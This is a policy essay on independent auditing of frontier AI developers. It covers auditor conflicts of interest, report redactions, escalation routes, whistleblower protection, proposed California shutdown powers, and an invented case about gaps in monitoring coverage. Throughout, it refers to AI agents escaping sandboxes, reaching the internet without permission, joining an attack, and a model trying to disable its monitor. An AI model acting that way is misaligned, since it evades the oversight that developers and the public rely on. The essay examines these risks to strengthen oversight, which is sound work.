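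AB 1405 would handle part of this case. The brother could not negotiate for the job during the audit, and a reasonable official would surely decide that his sister's shares impaired his independence. But the law would not stop her from offering him the job the day after he finished. It also could do little about his hope of being invited back as long as companies choose their own auditors. Bak-Coleman is right that disclosure cannot fix that problem, which is the best reason for taking the choice away from the company.

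Letting evaluators write the rules on their own independence is another form of self-policing. The Forum's conditions are a useful draft for the legislature, and several are stricter than current law, but a public body should decide whether an evaluator meets them.

### A small field with many ties

No official count of qualified auditors exists. As of early December 2026, California had designated no independent verification organizations and registered no AI auditors, because neither program had begun. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's membership is the nearest thing to a list of qualified auditors, but it includes the Center for Democracy & Technology, which is mainly an advocacy group. Anthropic had named three evaluators and OpenAI four. Both named METR, so the two companies had named at most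 six organizations between them.

Who could serve as an auditor depends on the job. Hundreds of accounting and consulting firms could check whether a company reviewed its safety framework on time. Many firms can also test software for security flaws, and Booz Allen, a large defense contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Very few organizations could question a laboratory's senior alignment researchers about a training run and recognize a wrong answer. Even so, the White House commitments also require Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire external auditors by the end of December.

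State fees could make the shortage slightly worse. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that the registry proposed in the bill's July 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law lets the agency charge auditors up to its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split a cost of that size equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily pay this, but a nonprofit with a dozen employees might decide not to register. The agency could avoid this problem by basing fees on auditors' revenue.

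Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier companies or alongside people who work there. Bak-Coleman points to Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluation group Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley also ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman argues that most of the Forum's members grew with funding from the movement.

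METR has attracted the most attention. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano founded the research group that METR split from in 2023. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, which has since sent a team to Anthropic. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies.

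METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit and that people from the laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

These replies are fair but only partly answer the concerns. Given Christiano's timing, the investigator was not examining a company her husband helped to govern, but it would be a serious conflict if she investigated OpenAI again. METR takes no money from laboratories, which answers the charge that it is for hire, but an evaluator might still be gentle with friends or with a company that may employ them later. The ties exist because the field is small, but they can still do harm.

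Evaluators' donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has long financed AI safety organizations. A donor like this may sincerely want evaluators to find faults while holding shares that would fall if they found a very serious one. An evaluator should at least publish its large donors' stakes in the companies it examines.

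The complaints about METR also conflict. Critics who focus on its ties to the companies fear that it will be too lenient, while critics of effective altruism more often fear that it will exaggerate the danger. Bak-Coleman describes the belief that AI will soon destroy humanity as a crank claim, so he has reasons to distrust these groups besides their funding. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR accepted the company's main conclusion about risk but criticized how the company had described its progress, which does not fit either complaint well.

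Neither side has offered measurements. Someone could compare reports by evaluators with and without close ties to a company, but too few exist so far.

Some of the proposed alternatives have worse conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. They have the expertise and would be strongly motivated to find faults, but also to exaggerate them and to copy each other's methods. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, who is presumably hard to intimidate, but he is one person and runs his own AI company. Government employees would have no contract with the company, though the government would have to recruit them from the same small group.

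### Rotation, disclosure and waiting periods

Rotation is one of the most common rules in other professions for people who must be close enough to a company to understand it. A nuclear plant's resident inspector may stay at most seven years. In the United States, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, and the European Union generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten.

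All of these periods look too long for AI, where a laboratory may replace most of its systems within a year. But a new team needs time to learn how a laboratory works and what its internal names mean, as the investigators who misread an agent's name at OpenAI found. If every team moved after six months, it might spend much of each posting learning these basics.

Rotating half the team at a time would lose less knowledge than replacing everybody. Replacing the whole auditing organization brings a fresher look at a company's systems, but there are so few of these organizations that METR and Apollo might swap places every year and take over each other's friendships at the companies. The same few groups would also learn every lab's secrets. I would rotate individuals first and wait to rotate organizations until there were more of them.

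Disclosure is less restrictive, since it doesn't remove anyone from the work. SB 813 already requires state-designated auditors to report each year on changes in funding or governance that affect their independence. Such a report may help officials assign auditors, but it is a weak protection by itself. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough.

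Much like those volunteers, an official who reads that an auditor used to work at Anthropic doesn't know how far to adjust for the tie. Disclosure is more useful when it leads to a decision, such as moving the auditor to another company or asking a second team to check the finding.

An auditor's past employment at a developer is probably less of a concern than any shares they still hold in it. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a former Anthropic employee who kept 0.001% of the company would have $20 million at stake. Requiring them to sell the shares before auditing Anthropic would remove that conflict without excluding all former employees. AB 1405's general ban on financial interests that impair independence should cover a holding of this size, but a specific rule would avoid disputes over whether it does.

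Waiting periods for auditors who want to join a company they have audited have bigger drawbacks. An auditor hoping for a job there next month has a reason to go easy on the company, so the 12-month ban that lawmakers removed from AB 1405 had a sound purpose. But in a field with few large employers, the ban could drive people away from auditing. Someone who had audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same year couldn't work for any of them for the next 12 months. Many engineers would take a job at one of those companies instead of becoming auditors.

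The state or a common fund could make the waiting period easier by paying departing auditors to stay away from the companies they had audited. If ten auditors left each year and each received $500,000, this would cost $5 million a year. They could spend their year of waiting training new auditors, who are the scarcest resource in the plan.

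## What auditors would report and who could act on it

Anthropic took less than a day to fix one of the monitoring bugs that METR's David Rein found in March 2026. The fix seems to have been voluntary. GovAI points out that METR's published account describes no formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had refused.

Most companies would fix a bug like that. Other findings might delay a release or be expensive to fix, or the company might think they are wrong. What happens then depends on who hears about the finding and whether any of them can give the company an order.

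### What the public would learn

GovAI distinguishes four levels of public disclosure. At the lowest, nobody outside learns that a review took place. The auditor reports privately to the company, which can fix its flaws without embarrassment. Companies are therefore more likely to agree to such a review, but they face no public pressure to fix anything.

At the next level, the auditor announces the company's name and the purpose and dates of the review. In one respect this may be worse than announcing nothing, because people may assume that a company that was reviewed also passed. That assumption would be very useful to a company after an embarrassing incident.

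A summary report gives the scope of the review, the main findings, the auditor's access, the limitations and the recommendations, but little of the evidence. It could include a standard rating to help readers compare companies. GovAI worries that a summary might omit a near miss that exposed an important weakness. Such an omission seems likely if the auditor and the company have to agree on which findings fit into two pages.

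A detailed report adds the methods, the evidence and the questions the auditor could not settle. Outside researchers can then check the reasoning and tell firm conclusions from guesses. A detailed report also takes longer to prepare and is more likely to reveal sensitive information.

GovAI recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, which is also how often SB 53 by default requires large developers to send the state summaries of internal risk. Each auditor's report would list any earlier recommendations that the company had not yet carried out. The company would publish a reply giving its plan and timetable for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others, followed by progress updates. The reply may be as useful as the report, because a company that misses a deadline it set publicly will have to explain why.

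Auditors should withhold some details from the public until the company has repaired the flaw. A description of an unmonitored route out of a laboratory would help an attacker, and a later model might also learn about it, since developers train models on public text. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used software, generally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. GovAI suggests that auditors recommend repair periods. A law could set a default period so that auditors wouldn't have to negotiate one for every flaw.

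### Who controls the text

GovAI would give companies a narrow right to redact particular facts from a report, but the auditor would keep editorial control, deciding what the report concludes and how to word it. The company would see a draft and have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions.

Dario Amodei's proposal is similar. As GovAI describes it, a company could remove information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

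OpenAI's terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack allowed much broader redactions. The company could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. If it had redacted everything the terms allowed, METR and Redwood Research could have published little more than that description after six days at OpenAI. Their report contains a great deal of nonpublic detail, so OpenAI evidently did not use this right in full, but another company might, or OpenAI might after a more embarrassing incident.

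Amodei's terms are better, though "commercially sensitive" could describe almost anything about a frontier model. Suppose an auditor found that a model due for release had tried to disable its monitor. The company could plausibly argue that the news would benefit competitors. The rule protecting unfavorable findings should override this argument, but someone has to decide which rule applies. A private contract would need to name a neutral person to decide, or the two sides would be left arguing.

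GovAI wants auditors to tell readers whether any redactions are material to the conclusions. This warning is useful, but readers still can't tell whether the missing passages would make the company look better or worse. Readers also need to know where the gaps are. The four companies in METR's study did not have to approve its report, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

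A still stronger right would be an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings altogether as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to admit auditors, but the company would have the most reason to use the clause on the most damaging reports. If reports normally appeared every quarter, readers would at least notice a missing one. GovAI discusses the clause as an option but concludes that auditors need a guarantee that companies cannot block their findings.

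A legal mandate could also give the state a fuller version of the auditor's report than the public gets, as SB 1047 would have done. Redactions would still keep secrets from competitors, but an official could check whether the redactions hid anything else. This would help little if the state had nobody with the expertise to understand what was removed.

### How a serious finding moves up

GovAI recommends that auditors give their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person would be formally accountable for the company's response. This is easy to set up and makes it harder for the criticized team to suppress the finding. But the officer still works for the company and may lack the authority to stop a release the chief executive wants.

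If the finding is serious or the response is inadequate, the auditor would take it to the board or another oversight body. GovAI gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as examples. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. They don't manage the company, so they might have to act through the board. Directors can overrule an executive, but they can also decide that the auditor is being too cautious.

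For now, GovAI recommends stopping there because it expects companies to be less willing to admit auditors voluntarily if those auditors can report them to the government. It would later add a government body for exceptional cases in which the company's own governance had failed. The auditor would write officials a separate report with few redactions, perhaps about a possible legal violation or an imminent safety threat. Under a mandate, companies could not refuse to take part, so there would be less reason to leave this step out.

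GovAI does not settle how serious a finding must be to move up a level. It also notes that an auditor who is no longer on site may not learn until the next visit that the company has ignored a warning. Continuous assessment would avoid that delay.

Financial auditors have a stricter rule under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act. An auditor who discovers that a listed company has probably broken the law must make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the violation is material and the company's managers fail to deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor does not receive a copy of the notice in time, it must send the Commission its own report within another business day. The law shields the auditor from private lawsuits over what that report contains.

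Auditors rarely send such reports, perhaps because most companies act before the deadline or because auditors are reluctant to conclude that a client has broken the law. California could copy the deadlines, but it would need a different trigger, since an AI agent can escape its sandbox without the company violating any law. It would also need a faster route for emergencies, because a report that reached the board on a Friday might not reach the Commission until Tuesday.

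### When auditors need to speak outside the usual route

Embedded auditors will probably have to sign confidentiality agreements, which may also control how they store their notes, what they can take off site and when they must delete it. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, but GovAI warns that too much company control over notes can undermine an audit's independence. A neutral party could hold the notes to prevent the auditor from taking secrets home and the company from destroying evidence that a later investigator might need.

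Confidentiality agreements can go well beyond protecting secrets. In 2024, journalists discovered that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An auditor's contract should explicitly allow reports to the authorities.

Auditors also need legal protection for their tests, because trying to get an AI agent past a company's security controls can look like hacking. GovAI proposes a safe harbor, a promise by the company not to sue auditors for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends making a similar promise to researchers who look for flaws in computer systems. The scope is hard to define, however. An auditor who followed a suspicious log into another team's system might lose protection,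 so auditors might drop promising leads to stay within scope.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of AI developers, so they leave out an auditor who works for METR. Johnson reported that the November recommendations would extend the protections to contractors and former employees. That might still not cover auditors, because METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its work there, and a lawyer could argue that its staff are therefore not contractors. The legislature could settle this by naming auditors in the bill.

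GovAI also proposes protecting auditors from retaliation by their own employers, who might prefer them to keep quiet. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Both auditors and employees could rely on this protection. But a dangerous gap in a company's monitoring may not violate any law until California writes a standard that forbids it, so reporting one may not be protected.

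A court can order auditors to hand over notes and reports, regardless of their contracts. The same week that the recommendations appeared, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. An auditor's notes about monitoring could be important evidence for either side in a case like this.

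GovAI suggests that auditors tell the company about such a demand where the law allows and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. That would protect secrets without hiding evidence from the court. A company's lawyers would still prefer that auditors report the most serious findings by telephone, which is one reason to require written reports.

### What California could do with a finding

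Bonta's lawsuit shows that the state can already respond to an incident, but he filed it four months after the attack. The November recommendations would give the state faster ways to act.

The proposal would cut the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Companies would still have 24 hours to report imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek. The shorter deadline alone would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its involvement in an incident two days after its own alarm.

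A broader definition of an incident might have mattered more. In his September order, Newsom had asked for advice on requiring companies to report a range of losses of control, including the kind that had recently come to light. If the definition had covered the forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May, the state could have heard about the problem weeks before the attack. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognize the access as reportable. An embedded auditor could check the company's logs for incidents it had missed or chosen not to report.

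The order also raised the possibility that independent organizations would verify the risk assessments companies file. An auditor who disagreed with an assessment could then say so to the Office of Emergency Services when the company filed it.

More reports would mean more work for that office. The Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how to sort incident reports, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If the office received a report of every sandbox escape within 48 hours, it would need people who could quickly tell a harmless mistake from the start of an attack.

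**Emergency shutdown.** Companies would first have to show that they could shut down their own models. Newsom's order had suggested that independent organizations continually test this ability, and auditors already inside a laboratory would be well placed to do it. According to Newsweek, the report describes the "kill switch" as a system with several layers of intervention. A company might, for example, revoke one agent's passwords, suspend every agent working on a project or halt a whole training run.

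The state would step in if the company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026), quoting Politico, describes a different test, under which officials could intervene if they determined that models were at risk of going rogue. A model can be at risk of going rogue before it has done anything, and a company that promises to investigate has not clearly refused to act. The legislature would have to choose between the two tests or combine them.

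The governor's summary gives the power to "the state" without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services is a natural candidate because it receives the incident reports and is used to making urgent decisions. The Attorney General has more experience in proving that a company broke the law, but that may matter less in an emergency. Whoever decides will need technical advice from someone other than the company.

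The summary also does not make a shutdown automatic after an auditor's finding. Under federal surface mining law, by contrast, an inspector who finds that a coal mine poses an imminent danger to the public must immediately order the dangerous part of the operation to stop. The mine's owner can ask for temporary relief and must get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld these orders in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), partly because the owner could get a prompt hearing afterward.

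California could use a similar procedure for AI, but its auditors would be private, so it would be legally safer for an auditor's warning to start an urgent review and for a public official to decide whether to issue the order. The review need not cause much delay if the law set a deadline of a few hours.

A shutdown order can stop a model on the company's computers, but it might not stop an agent that has copied itself to someone else's. If a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall all the copies. The power to order a shutdown is therefore most useful early, when the evidence is weakest and officials depend most on what auditors can tell them.

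A cap on recursive self-improvement would be a continuing limit, so officials would usually have time to gather evidence and hear the company's objections. Johnson reported that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they were using to automate AI development.

Computing power is a sensible thing to measure because a limit on it would be easier to check than a limit on the speed of progress, provided that auditors could catch mislabeled jobs. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up was so uncertain that a legal limit based on speed would lead to repeated disputes. But the governor's summary does not give a figure for the computing cap or explain how officials would choose one.

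The state would also license the auditors and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or technical skill, Johnson reported. The report also suggests that the legislature consider having state officials assign auditors to companies. Newsom's order moved the deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organizations to May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. If the agency meets that deadline, California could have some designated auditors before the Assure Act is likely to take effect.

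### An invented example: the missing tenth

Larkspur, an imaginary frontier developer in San Francisco, tells the public that it monitors 99.9 percent of its internal agents' activity. An embedded auditor examines a week of logs containing 1 million agent actions and finds that the monitoring system missed 10 percent of them.

Larkspur disputes this. It says that 99,000 of the missed actions took place in a sealed test environment, where agents can do no harm, so it excludes them. That leaves 901,000 actions, of which the system missed 1,000, for coverage of about 99.9 percent. The auditor replies that OpenAI also thought its test environment was isolated. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether to count actions in the sealed environment.

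The table shows what would happen to the finding under a voluntary agreement on Amodei's terms, the White House accord as the press reported it, and the California recommendations as the governor summarized them. "Undefined" means that the arrangement, as described, has no rule for that step.

| Step | Voluntary agreement | White House accord | California proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor gets the logs | Yes, if Larkspur's risk staff can see them | Undefined | Undefined |
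| Someone decides what counts as monitored | Larkspur | Larkspur, under its own standards | The state, under standards not yet written |
| Finding goes above the safety team | Undefined | Yes, to a board committee | Undefined |
| Someone settles the dispute | Undefined | The committee, by a test left undefined | Undefined |
| Public learns of the finding | Yes, with limited redactions | Undefined | Undefined |
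| State learns of the finding | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined unless it counts as an incident |
| Someone outside can order a repair | No | No | Yes, but the official and the threshold are undefined |

Under the voluntary agreement, the auditor writes a report and Larkspur asks to redact the description of the sealed environment, which is fair because the description might help an attacker. But without it, readers can't judge whether the environment is sealed. The auditor can tell them that the redaction is material and publish the figure of one tenth. Larkspur publishes a reply defending 99.9 percent, and most readers have no way to decide between the two figures.

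Customers might complain, and Larkspur might extend its monitoring to avoid further trouble, or it might do nothing. The Attorney General could try to show that Larkspur's public figure was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, but Larkspur would answer that it had used a reasonable definition in good faith. If it had explained the definition in its safety framework, it would probably win.

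The accord would put the disagreement before independent directors. Larkspur's internal team tells them that its controls work, and the auditor tells them that a tenth of the activity is unmonitored. The directors can order management to monitor the sealed environment, which is more than the voluntary agreement guarantees. But if they side with management, the matter can end there, and the public might never hear about the disagreement.

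Under the California proposal, much would depend on the wording of the state's standard. If it required companies to monitor agents in any environment from which they could reach the internet, the auditor could test Larkspur's claim by trying to get an agent onto the internet. If that worked, Larkspur would be in violation. If the standard required only "reasonable" monitoring, the same argument would continue in front of a state official.

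Larkspur would probably not have to report the gap within 48 hours, because a gap in monitoring may not count as an incident if no agent has done anything wrong. An order to correct the problem, which Thomas Woodside listed among the recommended powers, would make more sense than using the shutdown power, since there is nothing yet for Larkspur to contain. But the legislature would have to decide who could issue such an order, how much proof they would need and whether Larkspur had to comply while it appealed.

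The gap could also make a cap on recursive self-improvement harder to enforce. If the agents in the sealed environment were helping to design Larkspur's next model, their activity might be missing from the company's figures.

Suppose that three weeks after the auditor warned about the sealed environment, an agent in it connects to an outside company's server. If the law counts this as a loss of control, Larkspur has at most 48 hours to report it. If Larkspur also refuses to stop the agents, the state can order it to shut them down. Monitoring the environment while the two sides argued would have taken some computing power and a few engineers' time, so the law could reasonably require temporary monitoring as soon as an auditor reports a gap of this size.
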